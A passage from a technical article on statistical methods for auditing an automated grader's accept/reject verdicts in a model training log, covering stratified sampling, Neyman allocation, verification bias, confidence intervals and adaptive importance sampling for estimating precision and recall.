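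Post-stratification requires no extra labels, so an auditor with a uniform sample has little reason not to use it. But it needs at least one labeled output in each stratum, which a small uniform sample may not include. In the example log, 8% of uniform samples of 50 contain no accepted outputs.

### Bias and confidence intervals

The estimated totals are unbiased, but recall is a ratio of totals, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. The effect is easiest to see by varying the number of correct outputs that the auditor finds among the 200 rejected ones, while holding the accepted count at 160:

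| Correct rejected outputs found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated recall | 100% | 89.4% | 80.8% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% |

Finding two fewer than the expected four raises the estimate by 13 points, but finding two more lowers it by only 9. Weighting every possible count by its probability gives an average estimate of 69.5%, 1.7 points above the true recall. This bias is small next to the standard error of about 11 points, but it can be serious when recall is low and the sample is small. Webber describes a collection in which a search retrieved 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so the true recall was 25%. With 100 labels on the retrieved documents and 100 on the 100,000 others, the average estimate was 31%.

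The same asymmetry makes the usual confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, unreliable. If the auditor finds only one correct rejected output, which happens in about 7% of audits, the interval runs from 71% to an impossible 108% and misses the true recall of 67.8%. If the auditor finds none, the interval is a single point at 100%. Overall in this example, the nominal 95% interval misses the true recall in about 12% of audits, and in about three-quarters of these misses the whole interval lies above the true value.

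Webber tested nine kinds of interval in simulations. In the simulation modelled on legal searches, where relevant documents were rare, the usual interval contained the true recall 86% of the time on average. An interval that treated recall as a simple proportion, ignoring the different sampling rates, did so only 70% of the time. He recommends a Bayesian method whose intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average. For each stratum, the method adds 0.5 to each of the counts of correct and wrong labels, then derives a probability distribution for the number of correct outputs. It then draws a random total from each distribution, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For an audit that finds one correct rejected output, this gives an interval of about 65% to 99%, which includes the true value.

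The bootstrap can give an interval for any measure that the auditor can calculate from the labels. The auditor resamples the labels with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. In a stratified audit, the auditor must resample within each stratum, drawing 200 labels from accepted outputs and 200 from rejected ones. If the auditor drew 400 from the pooled labels instead, the number from accepted outputs would vary, although the audit design fixed it at 200. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 resamples of this kind and estimated precision at 94.4%, with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%.

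For the expected counts in the example, the bootstrap interval for recall runs from roughly 50% to 90%. But if none of the 200 labeled rejected outputs is correct, no resample will contain a correct rejected output, and the interval again shrinks to the single point 100%.

Webber points out that this failure gives people who evaluate their own systems an incentive to check fewer rejected outputs, because a smaller sample is more likely to contain no wrongly rejected ones. In the example, the chance of finding no correct output is 2% when 200 rejected outputs are labeled and 36% when 50 are, and the estimated recall would then be 100%. An interval that stays wide when the count is zero removes most of the advantage of checking fewer.

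### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers encountered the error of pooling raw counts when they evaluated screening tests. A screening test is cheap, but the definitive check may be a biopsy, which doctors order mainly for patients who test positive. The patients with a known diagnosis are then not typical of the people who took the test. Begg and Greenes named this problem verification bias in 1983 and published a correction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the bias makes sensitivity, the medical counterpart of recall, come out too high and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, come out too low.

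Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. Correcting for the unequal biopsy rates assumes that disease was as common among people without biopsies as among biopsied people with the same scan result. Each biopsied person with an abnormal scan therefore represents 100/75 people, and each with a normal scan represents 400/40. An auditor of a grader would weight sampled outputs the same way. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%, so the scan now appears specific but not sensitive,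 rather than the opposite.

Medicine also has a counterpart to precision, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with a positive test who have the disease. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* confirms that this value stays unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive check. It becomes biased if doctors also use other information about the patient to decide.

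Researchers often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and that a later review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The medical correction assumes that only the test result affected which patients got a biopsy, but doctors also consider symptoms and family history, which the researcher may not know. An auditor can make this assumption true by drawing outputs at random within each verdict. It fails if the auditor instead picks rejected outputs that look promising, such as programs that failed only one test. Weighting by verdict alone would then count these near misses as typical of all 95,000 rejections and make recall look too low. An auditor who wants to give near misses extra attention can make them a separate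 stratum, much as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the medical correction to patients who took three screening tests.

Weighting removes the bias but leaves the result sensitive to a few cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, each diseased person with a normal scan counts as ten people, so finding 2 such cases instead of 5 would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. They also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 participants, of whom 10% had the disease and 10% received the definitive check. They measured the test by its AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The corrected AUCs averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. That is about as uncertain as a study of 100 people who all received the definitive check.

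Published results can depend on a single patient. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of the 435 participants received the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the examined women who had tested negative had the disease. One such case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

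## Choosing strata and dividing the audit budget

An equal split of 400 labels gave a good estimate of precision and a poor one of recall. To do better, the auditor can calculate how many labels to assign to each stratum for the measure of interest, and can define strata so that the outputs within each are more alike.

### Neyman allocation

The standard rule for dividing a sample across strata bears the name of the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. It is easiest to derive for a simple total, such as the number of correct outputs in the whole log. Let stratum *h* contain *N<sub>h</sub>* outputs and receive *n<sub>h</sub>* of the *n* labels. Its spread, *S<sub>h</sub>*, is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no answer to "is this output correct?". If a share *p* of the stratum is correct, the spread is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is 0.5 when half the outputs are correct and 0 when all or none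 are. The variance of the estimated total is

variance = sum over strata of *N<sub>h</sub>*² *S<sub>h</sub>*² / *n<sub>h</sub>*

One more label in stratum *h* lowers the variance by about (*N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>*)². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor can reduce the variance by moving a label to the stratum with the larger gain. At the best division no such move helps, so *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>* is the same in every stratum. The labels are then proportional to stratum size times spread:

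*n<sub>h</sub>* = *n* × *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* / (sum of *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* over all strata)

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, proved this by separating the variance into terms, only one of which depends on how the sample is divided. Ignoring the small correction for drawing without replacement, and writing *A* for the sum of *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>*, the separation is

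variance = *A*²/*n* + sum of *n<sub>h</sub>* × (*N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>*/*n<sub>h</sub>* − *A*/*n*)²

The second term is the variance added by dividing the budget poorly. It is zero under Neyman's rule and grows with the square of the departure from it, so small departures add very little. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, point out that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had proposed the rule earlier and that Neyman did not acknowledge this.

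For yes-or-no answers, *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* is the square root of the number of correct outputs times the number of wrong ones. In the running example, this is √(4,000 × 1,000) = 2,000 for accepted outputs and √(1,900 × 93,100) = 13,300 for rejected ones. An auditor who wanted to estimate only the total number of correct outputs would assign 52 of the 400 labels to accepted outputs and 348 to rejected ones. If labels cost more in some strata, the auditor divides each *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* by the square root of the cost per label, so a stratum where labels cost four times as much gets half the labels it would otherwise.

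### Allocation for recall

An auditor who cares only about precision should use all 400 labels on accepted outputs. This gives a standard error of 2.0 points but no estimate of recall.

Recall depends on both strata, but errors in the two totals do not affect it equally. By the variance formula in the previous section, the estimate of correct accepted outputs, *T*, counts in proportion to the number of correct rejected outputs, *F*, and the other way round. Dividing both by *T* + *F* turns these factors into 1 − *R* and *R*, where *R* is recall. The best division for recall is then

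accepted labels : rejected labels = (1 − *R*) × *N<sub>A</sub>S<sub>A</sub>* : *R* × *N<sub>R</sub>S<sub>R</sub>*

where the subscripts stand for accepted and rejected. The factor 1 − *R* appears because *T* is in both the numerator and the denominator of recall. If the grader misses few correct outputs, an error in *T* almost cancels, and labels on accepted outputs add little.

The same formula follows when the spread is measured over each output's contribution to the error of the estimate, which was derived earlier for uniform samples. Statisticians call this contribution the influence function. The statistics blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (notstatschat, 2020) reports that McIsaac and Cook found the best sample for fitting a regression model by applying Neyman's rule to influence functions.

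In the example, the two sides of the ratio are 0.322 × 2,000 = 644 and 0.678 × 13,300 = 9,017, which gives 27 accepted and 373 rejected labels. The standard error of recall is their sum divided by √*n* times the number of correct outputs:

(644 + 9,017) / (√400 × 5,900) = 8.2 points

This is the best result that any split between accepted and rejected outputs can achieve, but after rounding it is no better than that of a reweighted uniform sample, which has about 20 accepted and 380 rejected labels.

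The factor 1 − *R* matters more in the second invented log, where the grader accepted 95,000 of 100,000 outputs and had a recall of 99.4%. Neyman's rule for the total number of correct outputs would put 378 of 400 labels on accepted outputs, while the rule for recall puts 36 on accepted outputs and 364 on the 5,000 rejected ones. The best division for the false positive rate is the reverse, with 364 labels on accepted outputs and 36 on rejected ones. It gives a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a uniform sample.

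### Splitting the rejected outputs

In the first log, the 373 rejected outputs that are labeled include only seven or eight correct ones on average. No other split of the 400 labels between accepted and rejected outputs gives a more precise recall estimate, so improving the estimate without adding labels requires dividing the rejected outputs into groups with different shares of correct outputs.

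Suppose the auditor runs a cheap second check on all 95,000 rejected outputs. It could be a looser answer matcher or a small language model that looks for correct answers the grader missed. It flags 4,000 outputs, of which 1,500 are correct. The remaining 91,000 contain the other 400 correct outputs. The rule for recall extends to any number of rejected strata, each with the factor *R*:

| Stratum | Outputs | Correct | *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* | Factor | Product | Labels |
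|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 644 | 43 |
| Rejected, flagged | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,936 | 0.678 | 1,313 | 87 |
| Rejected, not flagged | 91,000 | 400 | 6,020 | 0.678 | 4,081 | 270 |

The standard error of recall falls to 5.1 points. Without the second check, the auditor would need about 1,020 labels to reach the same standard error. The improvement comes from splitting the rejected stratum in two, which lowers its total *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* from 13,300 to about 7,960.

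The auditor still needs labels in the large unflagged stratum, even though fewer than one output in 200 there is correct. Leaving that stratum out would put recall at 4,000/5,500, or 72.7%, but the true value is 67.8%. Neyman warned against the same mistake in surveys of workers. Districts where 5% of people are workers can together contain as many workers as districts where 60% are, or more. Treating the flags as labels would be worse, since counting all 4,000 flagged outputs as correct would give a recall of 50%.

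The unflagged stratum also makes the 5.1 points less reliable. It contributes about two-thirds of the variance, and the auditor finds only 1.2 correct outputs on average among the 270 labeled there. In 30% of audits the auditor finds none, and the estimated recall is then about 72.7% if the other two strata give average results. It is 68.5% with one correct output and 64.8% with two. These jumps are much smaller than in the equal split, where finding no correct rejected output gave an estimated recall of 100%. But an interval based on the standard error would still be too narrow after an audit that found none, so the auditor has good reason to use the Bayesian interval that Webber recommends.

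For this reason, a second check should flag outputs even when the evidence is weak. If it flagged 8,000 outputs and caught 1,800 of the 1,900 correct ones, the best division of the audit budget would give a standard error of 4.2 points, even though more than three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) use this approach for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that precision and recall are suitable measures. To estimate recall, they train a classifier to score every comment that the moderation system left visible, divide the scores into bins, and sample at random within each bin. They recommend giving each bin the same number of comments rather than the same range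 of scores.

### Why a poor stratifier adds no bias

Like the grader's verdicts, the second check only sorts the outputs into strata, so its mistakes do not bias the estimate. If Wei and colleagues' classifier were inaccurate, or unfair to some groups of users, the estimate would only be less precise.

Suppose the second check is useless and flags 4,000 rejected outputs at random, of which 80 are correct. If the auditor trusts it and keeps the division of 43, 87 and 270 labels, the standard error of recall is 9.1 points, compared with 8.2 points without a second check. The error is larger because 87 labels went to a small stratum that was no more informative than the other rejected outputs. If the auditor knew the check was useless, the best division would sample all rejected outputs at the same rate, and the standard error would return to 8.2 points.

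Even a mediocre check can be useful for forming strata. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on personal attacks in one Reddit forum and used it to form strata in six others. They estimated that this reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, depending on the forum.

### One budget for precision and recall

Most auditors want to estimate both precision and recall. The best division for recall puts only 43 labels on accepted outputs, so the standard error of precision is 6.1 points. The table gives the standard errors, in points, for several ways of dividing 400 labels across the three strata.

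| Division | Accepted | Flagged | Unflagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to stratum size | 20 | 16 | 364 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Equal | 133 | 133 | 134 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Best for recall | 43 | 87 | 270 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Smallest sum of the two variances | 125 | 67 | 208 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| More weight on precision | 150 | 60 | 190 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Half on accepted outputs | 200 | 49 | 151 | 2.8 | 6.5 |

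The split of 150, 60 and 190 is a reasonable compromise, and it beats the equal split on both measures. To find such splits, the auditor can use Choi and colleagues' result that when the quantity to be minimised is a sum of terms *a<sub>h</sub>*/*n<sub>h</sub>*, the best *n<sub>h</sub>* is proportional to the square root of *a<sub>h</sub>*. The variances of precision and recall both have this form, so any weighted sum of them does too. Equal weights give 125, 67 and 208, and weighting precision's variance about 1.8 times as heavily as recall's gives 150, 60 and 190.

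A compromise adds little variance because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. Raising the number of accepted labels from 43 to 100, and dividing the other 300 optimally, increases the standard error of recall only from 5.1 to 5.4 points but cuts that of precision from 6.1 to 4.0. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of business surveys published by Statistics Canada, proves that a similar flat region exists for compromises between Neyman allocation and sampling in proportion to stratum size.

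Neyman advised proportional sampling when a survey has many unrelated purposes, or when nobody knows them in advance, because adjusting the allocation wrongly can increase the variance. An auditor of a grader usually knows which measures matter before collecting any labels, and proportional sampling does badly on both measures here.

### Strata by task type and difficulty

The log also records which task each output attempted, so the auditor can split the outputs under each verdict by task type or difficulty. A split is useful when the share of correct outputs differs greatly between the resulting strata. Suppose that 2,000 of the accepted outputs answer mathematics questions, with 1,980 correct, and the other 3,000 are programs, with 2,020 correct. Overall precision is still 80%, but the mathematics stratum has a spread of only 0.10. Neyman's rule assigns 50 of 400 labels to mathematics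 and 350 to programs, and the standard error of overall precision falls from 2.0 to 1.6 points. Reaching 1.6 points without the split would take about 620 labels. If the two types had equal numbers of accepted outputs and precisions of 82% and 78%, the split would reduce the standard error by less than 1%.

Difficulty is a convenient basis for strata because it can be estimated roughly from the log, as the share of attempts at each task that the grader accepted. An accepted output is more suspect on a task where the grader rejected almost every other attempt. Among rejected outputs, the most informative to audit may be those on tasks the model never solved, where Zhang and colleagues most often found tests that reject correct fixes.

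If the grader is a language model that reports its confidence, auditors can also stratify by that confidence. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, argue that a single true positive rate and a single false positive rate for a judge mix together cases of different difficulty. They divide outputs into equal-sized bins by the judge's confidence and estimate both rates in each bin.

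An auditor needs at least one label from every stratum to cover the whole log, and at least two to estimate the variance within a stratum. To avoid fractional label counts, Choi and colleagues first give each stratum one label, then assign the remaining labels one at a time to the stratum where the next label reduces the variance most. They also merge neighbouring strata until each contains at least 25 outputs. Reporting a separate figure for a stratum takes many more labels, because even with 50, a precision of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points.

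These minimums limit how finely the auditor can divide the log. Two verdicts, five task types and four levels of difficulty make 40 strata, and 10 labels in each would use up the whole budget of 400.

Comparing precision across strata can also mislead, because precision depends partly on how often the model succeeds. A grader with the same recall and false positive rate on easy and hard tasks will have higher precision on the easy ones.

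Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested programs that decide whether two company records belong to the same corporate group. The share of true matches ranged from 10.2% in one stratum to 97.3% in another. A program that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 18.5 in the first and 98.6 in the second. Because F1 depends on the share of true matches, Gupta compared strata by recall, which is calculated only from the true matches.

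The right measure for a grader depends on the purpose. For training, what matters is the share of rewards in a stratum that goes to wrong outputs, which is determined by precision. To find where the grader itself is weaker, the auditor should compare recall and the false positive rate across strata. Even then, a higher false positive rate may not mean a weaker grader, because some strata may contain more near misses, which are harder to reject than obvious failures. Gupta found a similar effect, where the stratum with the hardest matches had the easiest non-matches.

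### When the error rates are unknown

Neyman's rule requires knowing the spread in each stratum, which depends on the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. Neyman suggested a preliminary enquiry, now usually called a pilot sample. The auditor labels a few outputs from every stratum, estimates the spreads from them, and uses the rule to divide the rest of the budget.

A small pilot can miss rare cases. In the unflagged stratum, 96% of pilots of 10 labels contain no correct output. The estimated spread is then zero, and the rule would assign no more labels to the stratum that should get two-thirds of them. Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half a correct output and half a wrong one to each pilot's counts. A pilot with 0 correct out of 10 then gives an estimated share correct of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Wei and colleagues add one of each.

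In the example, suppose the pilot labels 10 outputs per stratum and finds 8 correct among the accepted, 4 among the flagged and none among the unflagged. With Choi and colleagues' adjustment, the rule for recall divides the other 370 labels into 48, 30 and 292. The adjustment makes the estimated share of correct outputs in the unflagged stratum ten times the true share, which shifts labels there from the flagged stratum.

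Choi and colleagues warn that simply pooling pilot labels with later labels can bias the final estimate. Suppose that 80% of the outputs in a large stratum are correct, and that the auditor labels 10, stops if all 10 are correct, and otherwise labels 40 more. The pilot is all correct 11% of the time, and the estimate then stays at 100%, while a pilot with too few correct outputs is diluted by 40 more labels. As a result, the pooled estimate averages 81.7%. In a stratum where correct outputs are rare, stopping when the pilot finds none biases the estimate downward, so the auditor would undercount the grader's missed successes and overstate recall.

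Their solution is to draw at least some new labels in every stratum and count the pilot outputs only for themselves. For a stratum of *N* outputs with a pilot of *m*,

estimated number correct = (correct in the pilot) + (*N* − *m*) × (share correct among the later labels)

This is unbiased because, whatever the pilot found, the later labels are a random sample of the remaining outputs. In a large stratum, though, the pilot labels have almost no influence on the estimate and are mainly useful for planning. In the example, the standard error of recall is 5.9 points, only about half a point below the 6.4 from an equal three-way split without a pilot. It would be 5.1 if the auditor had known the spreads.

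Experimenters divide participants between treatment and control groups much as an auditor divides labels between strata, and two studies of such experiments reach similarly cautious conclusions. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that an allocation based on a small pilot can give a higher variance than an equal split. This happens when the two groups have similar spreads, so there is little to gain, or when extreme outcomes are common relative to the spread. A rare yes-or-no outcome, such as a correct output in the unflagged stratum, is an example of the second case. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that the allocation depends on a ratio of estimated spreads. With a large pilot, the ratio is accurate and the allocation is as good as any, but with a small one the estimates can be far off.

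Wei and colleagues found that using too many strata wastes labels, because the pilot alone uses more labels than some strata need. They also found that larger pilots help when the cases of interest are rare, and that the extra labels are less likely to be wasted because such audits need many labels anyway. An auditor with only a few hundred labels may do better with a few strata and a rough guess at the error rates, perhaps from an earlier audit of the same grader.

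### Several outputs from the same task

A training log usually contains many attempts at each task, and reading the task may take longer than judging one more attempt. An auditor may therefore choose tasks at random and label several outputs from each. This saves time, but attempts at the same task share grading errors, which makes the estimate less precise.

Let *ρ* be the correlation between two accepted outputs from the same task in whether they are correct, and let *m* be the number labelled per task. If one output has variance *σ*², the sum of *m* outputs has variance *mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*², where the second part comes from the pairs. Averaging over *n* labels in total gives

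variance of precision = (*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation, or design effect. With *ρ* = 0.5 and 8 labels per task, it is 4.5, so 400 labels carry as much information as about 89 independent ones, and the standard error of the precision estimate rises from 2.0 to 4.2 points. If *ρ* were 1, the grader would be right about all accepted outputs for a task or wrong about all of them, so seven of the eight labels on each task would add no information. A later section describes an audit in which errors clustered by task.

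Neyman faced the same choice when sampling census records. He preferred many small districts to a few large ones because people who live near each other tend to be alike. For a 15% sample, he considered 3,000 small units much safer than 30 large ones.

Labelling more than one output per task can still pay if the first is expensive. If understanding a task takes 20 minutes and judging each output takes 5, then 10,000 minutes buy one label on each of 400 tasks, two on each of 333, or eight on each of 167. With *ρ* = 0.5, these are worth about 400, 444 and 296 independent labels. The best number per task is

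*m* = √[ (cost per task / cost per output) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* ]

which is 2 here and would be 6 if *ρ* were 0.1.

The weights must reflect both stages of the draw. Suppose the accepted outputs come from 800 tasks, and the auditor draws 100 tasks and labels 2 outputs from each. An output from a task with 40 accepted outputs has an inclusion probability of (100/800) × (2/40), or 1/160, so it counts as 160 outputs. An output from a task with 4 accepted outputs counts as 16. To calculate a bootstrap interval, the auditor must resample whole tasks, because resampling individual outputs would treat them as independent.

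The same correlation helps if the log contains few enough tasks for the auditor to sample from all of them. Suppose the accepted outputs come from 100 tasks, 50 from each, and the auditor labels 4 from every task. Each task is then a stratum, and a high *ρ* means that its outputs are alike. With *ρ* = 0.5, the standard error of precision for this log is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for a simple random sample of the same size. If the auditor instead wants to know the grader's precision on new tasks of the same kind, the 100 tasks are themselves a sample. The inflation factor is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the standard error is 3.2 points.

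## Importance sampling, output by output

In the previous section, the second check split rejected outputs into flagged and unflagged strata, and the auditor treated all outputs in a stratum alike. A second grader can often give more detail, such as an estimated chance that each output is correct. Using these scores to divide the outputs into ever finer strata soon exhausts the budget. Importance sampling avoids this by giving each output its own selection probability.

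The auditor makes *n* draws from the log. Each draw picks output *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, and these probabilities add up to 1. Output *i* is drawn *nq<sub>i</sub>* times on average, so each draw of it counts as 1/(*nq<sub>i</sub>*) outputs. As before, the estimated totals are right on average as long as every output that matters has some chance of selection, so the choice of probabilities affects only how much the estimates vary.

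### The best probabilities for a ratio

Precision and recall can both be written as a ratio of totals, *θ* = (sum of *f<sub>i</sub>*)/(sum of *g<sub>i</sub>*), with the denominator called *D*. For both measures, *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if output *i* is accepted and correct, and 0 otherwise. The value of *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the output is accepted (for precision) or correct (for recall), and 0 otherwise.

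By the delta method, the error in the estimated ratio is approximately

(error in the sum of *f<sub>i</sub>* − *θ* × error in the sum of *g<sub>i</sub>*) / *D*

This is the error in the estimated total of *d<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>* − *θg<sub>i</sub>*, divided by *D*. The true total of *d<sub>i</sub>* is zero, so a draw that picks output *i* contributes *d<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*, which averages zero and has variance equal to the sum of *d<sub>i</sub>*²/*q<sub>i</sub>* over the log. Averaging *n* independent draws gives

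variance of the estimate ≈ (1 / *nD*²) × sum of *d<sub>i</sub>*²/*q<sub>i</sub>*

The auditor doesn't know *d<sub>i</sub>* before labelling, because it depends on whether the output is correct. But if *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the output is correct, the auditor can replace *d<sub>i</sub>*² with its expected value, *h<sub>i</sub>*². By the argument behind Neyman allocation, the variance is then smallest when *q<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to *h<sub>i</sub>*, and the standard error is the sum of all the *h<sub>i</sub>* divided by *D*√*n*.

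Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, found the best probabilities for a family of measures that has precision at one end, recall at the other and F1 in the middle. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, extended the result to any ratio of two totals. Writing the verdict as 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the formulas for the two measures are:

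- recall: *h<sub>i</sub>* = |verdict − *R*| × √*p<sub>i</sub>*
- precision: *h<sub>i</sub>* = √[*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *P*)² + (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)*P*²] for accepted outputs, and 0 for rejected ones

The table applies them to a few outputs from the running example, with recall at 67.8% and precision at 80%. Only the ratios within a column matter.

| Verdict | Estimated chance of being correct | *h* for recall | *h* for precision |
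|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept | 95% | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Accept | 50% | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Accept | 5% | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Reject | 95% | 0.66 | 0 |
| Reject | 50% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reject | 5% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Reject | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0 |

To estimate recall, the auditor should favor outputs that are likely to be correct, because wrong ones don't enter the ratio. The auditor should also sample rejected outputs more heavily, since at a recall of 67.8%, finding a correct rejected output moves the estimate about twice as far as finding a correct accepted one. Using the square root of the chance that an output is correct keeps the sample from concentrating too much on likely candidates. A rejected output with a 1% chance of being correct gets a tenth of the sampling probability of one that is certain to be correct, rather than a hundredth.

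Rejected outputs don't affect precision, so the auditor should sample only accepted ones and favour those that are probably wrong. When precision is high, wrong acceptances are rarer than correct ones, and each one moves the estimate further. At a precision of 80%, an accepted output that is surely wrong gets four times the sampling probability of one that is surely correct.

An auditor who wants to estimate both precision and recall can use the sampling probabilities for F1. If the second grader's estimates match the true shares in the three strata of the previous section (80%, 37.5% and 0.44%), 400 draws for F1 fall on about 127 accepted, 79 flagged and 194 unflagged outputs. This is close to the compromise division found earlier.

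Labels may differ in cost, for instance because some outputs are much longer. Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, extends the sampling probabilities to costs that vary by item. As with strata, the auditor divides each *h<sub>i</sub>* by the square root of that item's cost.

Importance sampling can be less precise than stratified sampling. With those same three score levels, the best sampling probabilities for estimating recall give about 80 draws from accepted outputs, 92 from flagged ones and 228 from unflagged ones, with a standard error of 6.1 points. Stratified sampling with Neyman's rule had a standard error of 5.1 points using the same information. It does better because it fixes the number of labels in each stratum and uses each stratum's exact size, while in importance sampling the number of accepted outputs drawn varies by chance.

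This variation also limits the precision of importance sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein show that even if the auditor knew exactly which outputs were correct and used that knowledge only to set the sampling probabilities, the variance of recall would be 4*R*²(1 − *R*)²/*n*. In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points with 400 draws. Correct accepted outputs raise the estimate and correct rejected outputs lower it, and the mix of the two in the sample varies by chance. Accuracy has no such limit because every error moves the estimate in the same direction.

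### Adapting the probabilities as labels arrive

The formula for recall contains *R*, the number the auditor wants to estimate, and *p<sub>i</sub>*, the unknown chance that output *i* is correct.

A poor guess at recall does little harm. In the three-level example, probabilities calculated with a guess of 50% give a standard error of 6.4 points instead of 6.1, and a guess of 90% gives 7.2. Errors in *p<sub>i</sub>* can do much more harm. Sawade and colleagues used the evaluated model's own scores for *p<sub>i</sub>*, but Poms and colleagues object that many neural networks' scores do not match the true frequencies, particularly for rare categories.

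An adaptive audit improves both guesses as it goes. The algorithm of Marchant and Rubinstein works like this when applied to recall:

1. Set the first probabilities from the second grader's scores and a guess at recall.
2. Draw a batch of outputs, and record the probability with which each one was drawn.
3. Label the batch.
4. Use all the labels so far to update a model of correctness, which estimates *p<sub>i</sub>* for every output in the log.
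5. Recalculate recall and the probabilities, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Weight each label by the probability recorded when that output was drawn, and calculate the final recall.

Suppose the second grader gives flagged outputs a 90% chance of being correct, when 37.5% of them actually are. Flagged outputs then make up about 32% of the first batch. Once the labels have corrected the estimate, their share falls to 23%.

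Step 6 uses the old probabilities because the auditor set each one before seeing the label, so every weighted label is right on average whatever the earlier labels showed. Suppose an audit of 400 draws picks an output in the first batch when its probability is 1 in 100,000, and later updates raise that probability to 1 in 10,000. The label still counts as 250 outputs, not 25, because its weight depends on the probability at the time of the draw. Using the old probabilities avoids the bias that Choi and colleagues found in pooled pilots, where the pilot's result changed the weight of its own labels.

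Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of draws grows, under two conditions. First, every output that could affect the measure must have a positive chance of selection at every stage. For recall, this means every correct output. Second, the expected square of an output's relative weight, given the labels so far, must stay below a fixed limit. The relative weight is the output's probability in a uniform sample divided by its actual probability of selection. Without the second condition, the selection probabilities of a few outputs could shrink towards zero during the audit, and rare draws of those outputs would dominate the result.

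The best probabilities can break the first condition. If the model of correctness puts the chance for some rejected output at exactly zero, so does the formula, and no later label can reveal the mistake. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, a paper about programs that match database records, therefore mix the best probabilities with uniform ones:

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *ε* × (uniform probability) + (1 − *ε*) × (best probability)

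The uniform part guarantees every output a minimum probability, or floor. Their later algorithm instead builds a floor into the formula for *h<sub>i</sub>* and lowers it as the audit labels more of the log, so the probabilities can approach the best ones.

Researchers have used several models of correctness. The 2017 method divides items into strata by score and estimates one probability for each. The later one arranges the strata in a tree, so a label in one stratum also shifts the estimates for its neighbours. Poms and colleagues fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities and never falls as the score rises. Their first batch has 10 labels, and the batch size doubles each time. Marchant and Rubinstein recommend small batches because frequent updates make better use of labels, though several people labelling at once need larger ones. *Active sampling* (2022) applies the same idea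 to surveys. It starts with a simple random sample and moves towards the best sampling probabilities as information accumulates.

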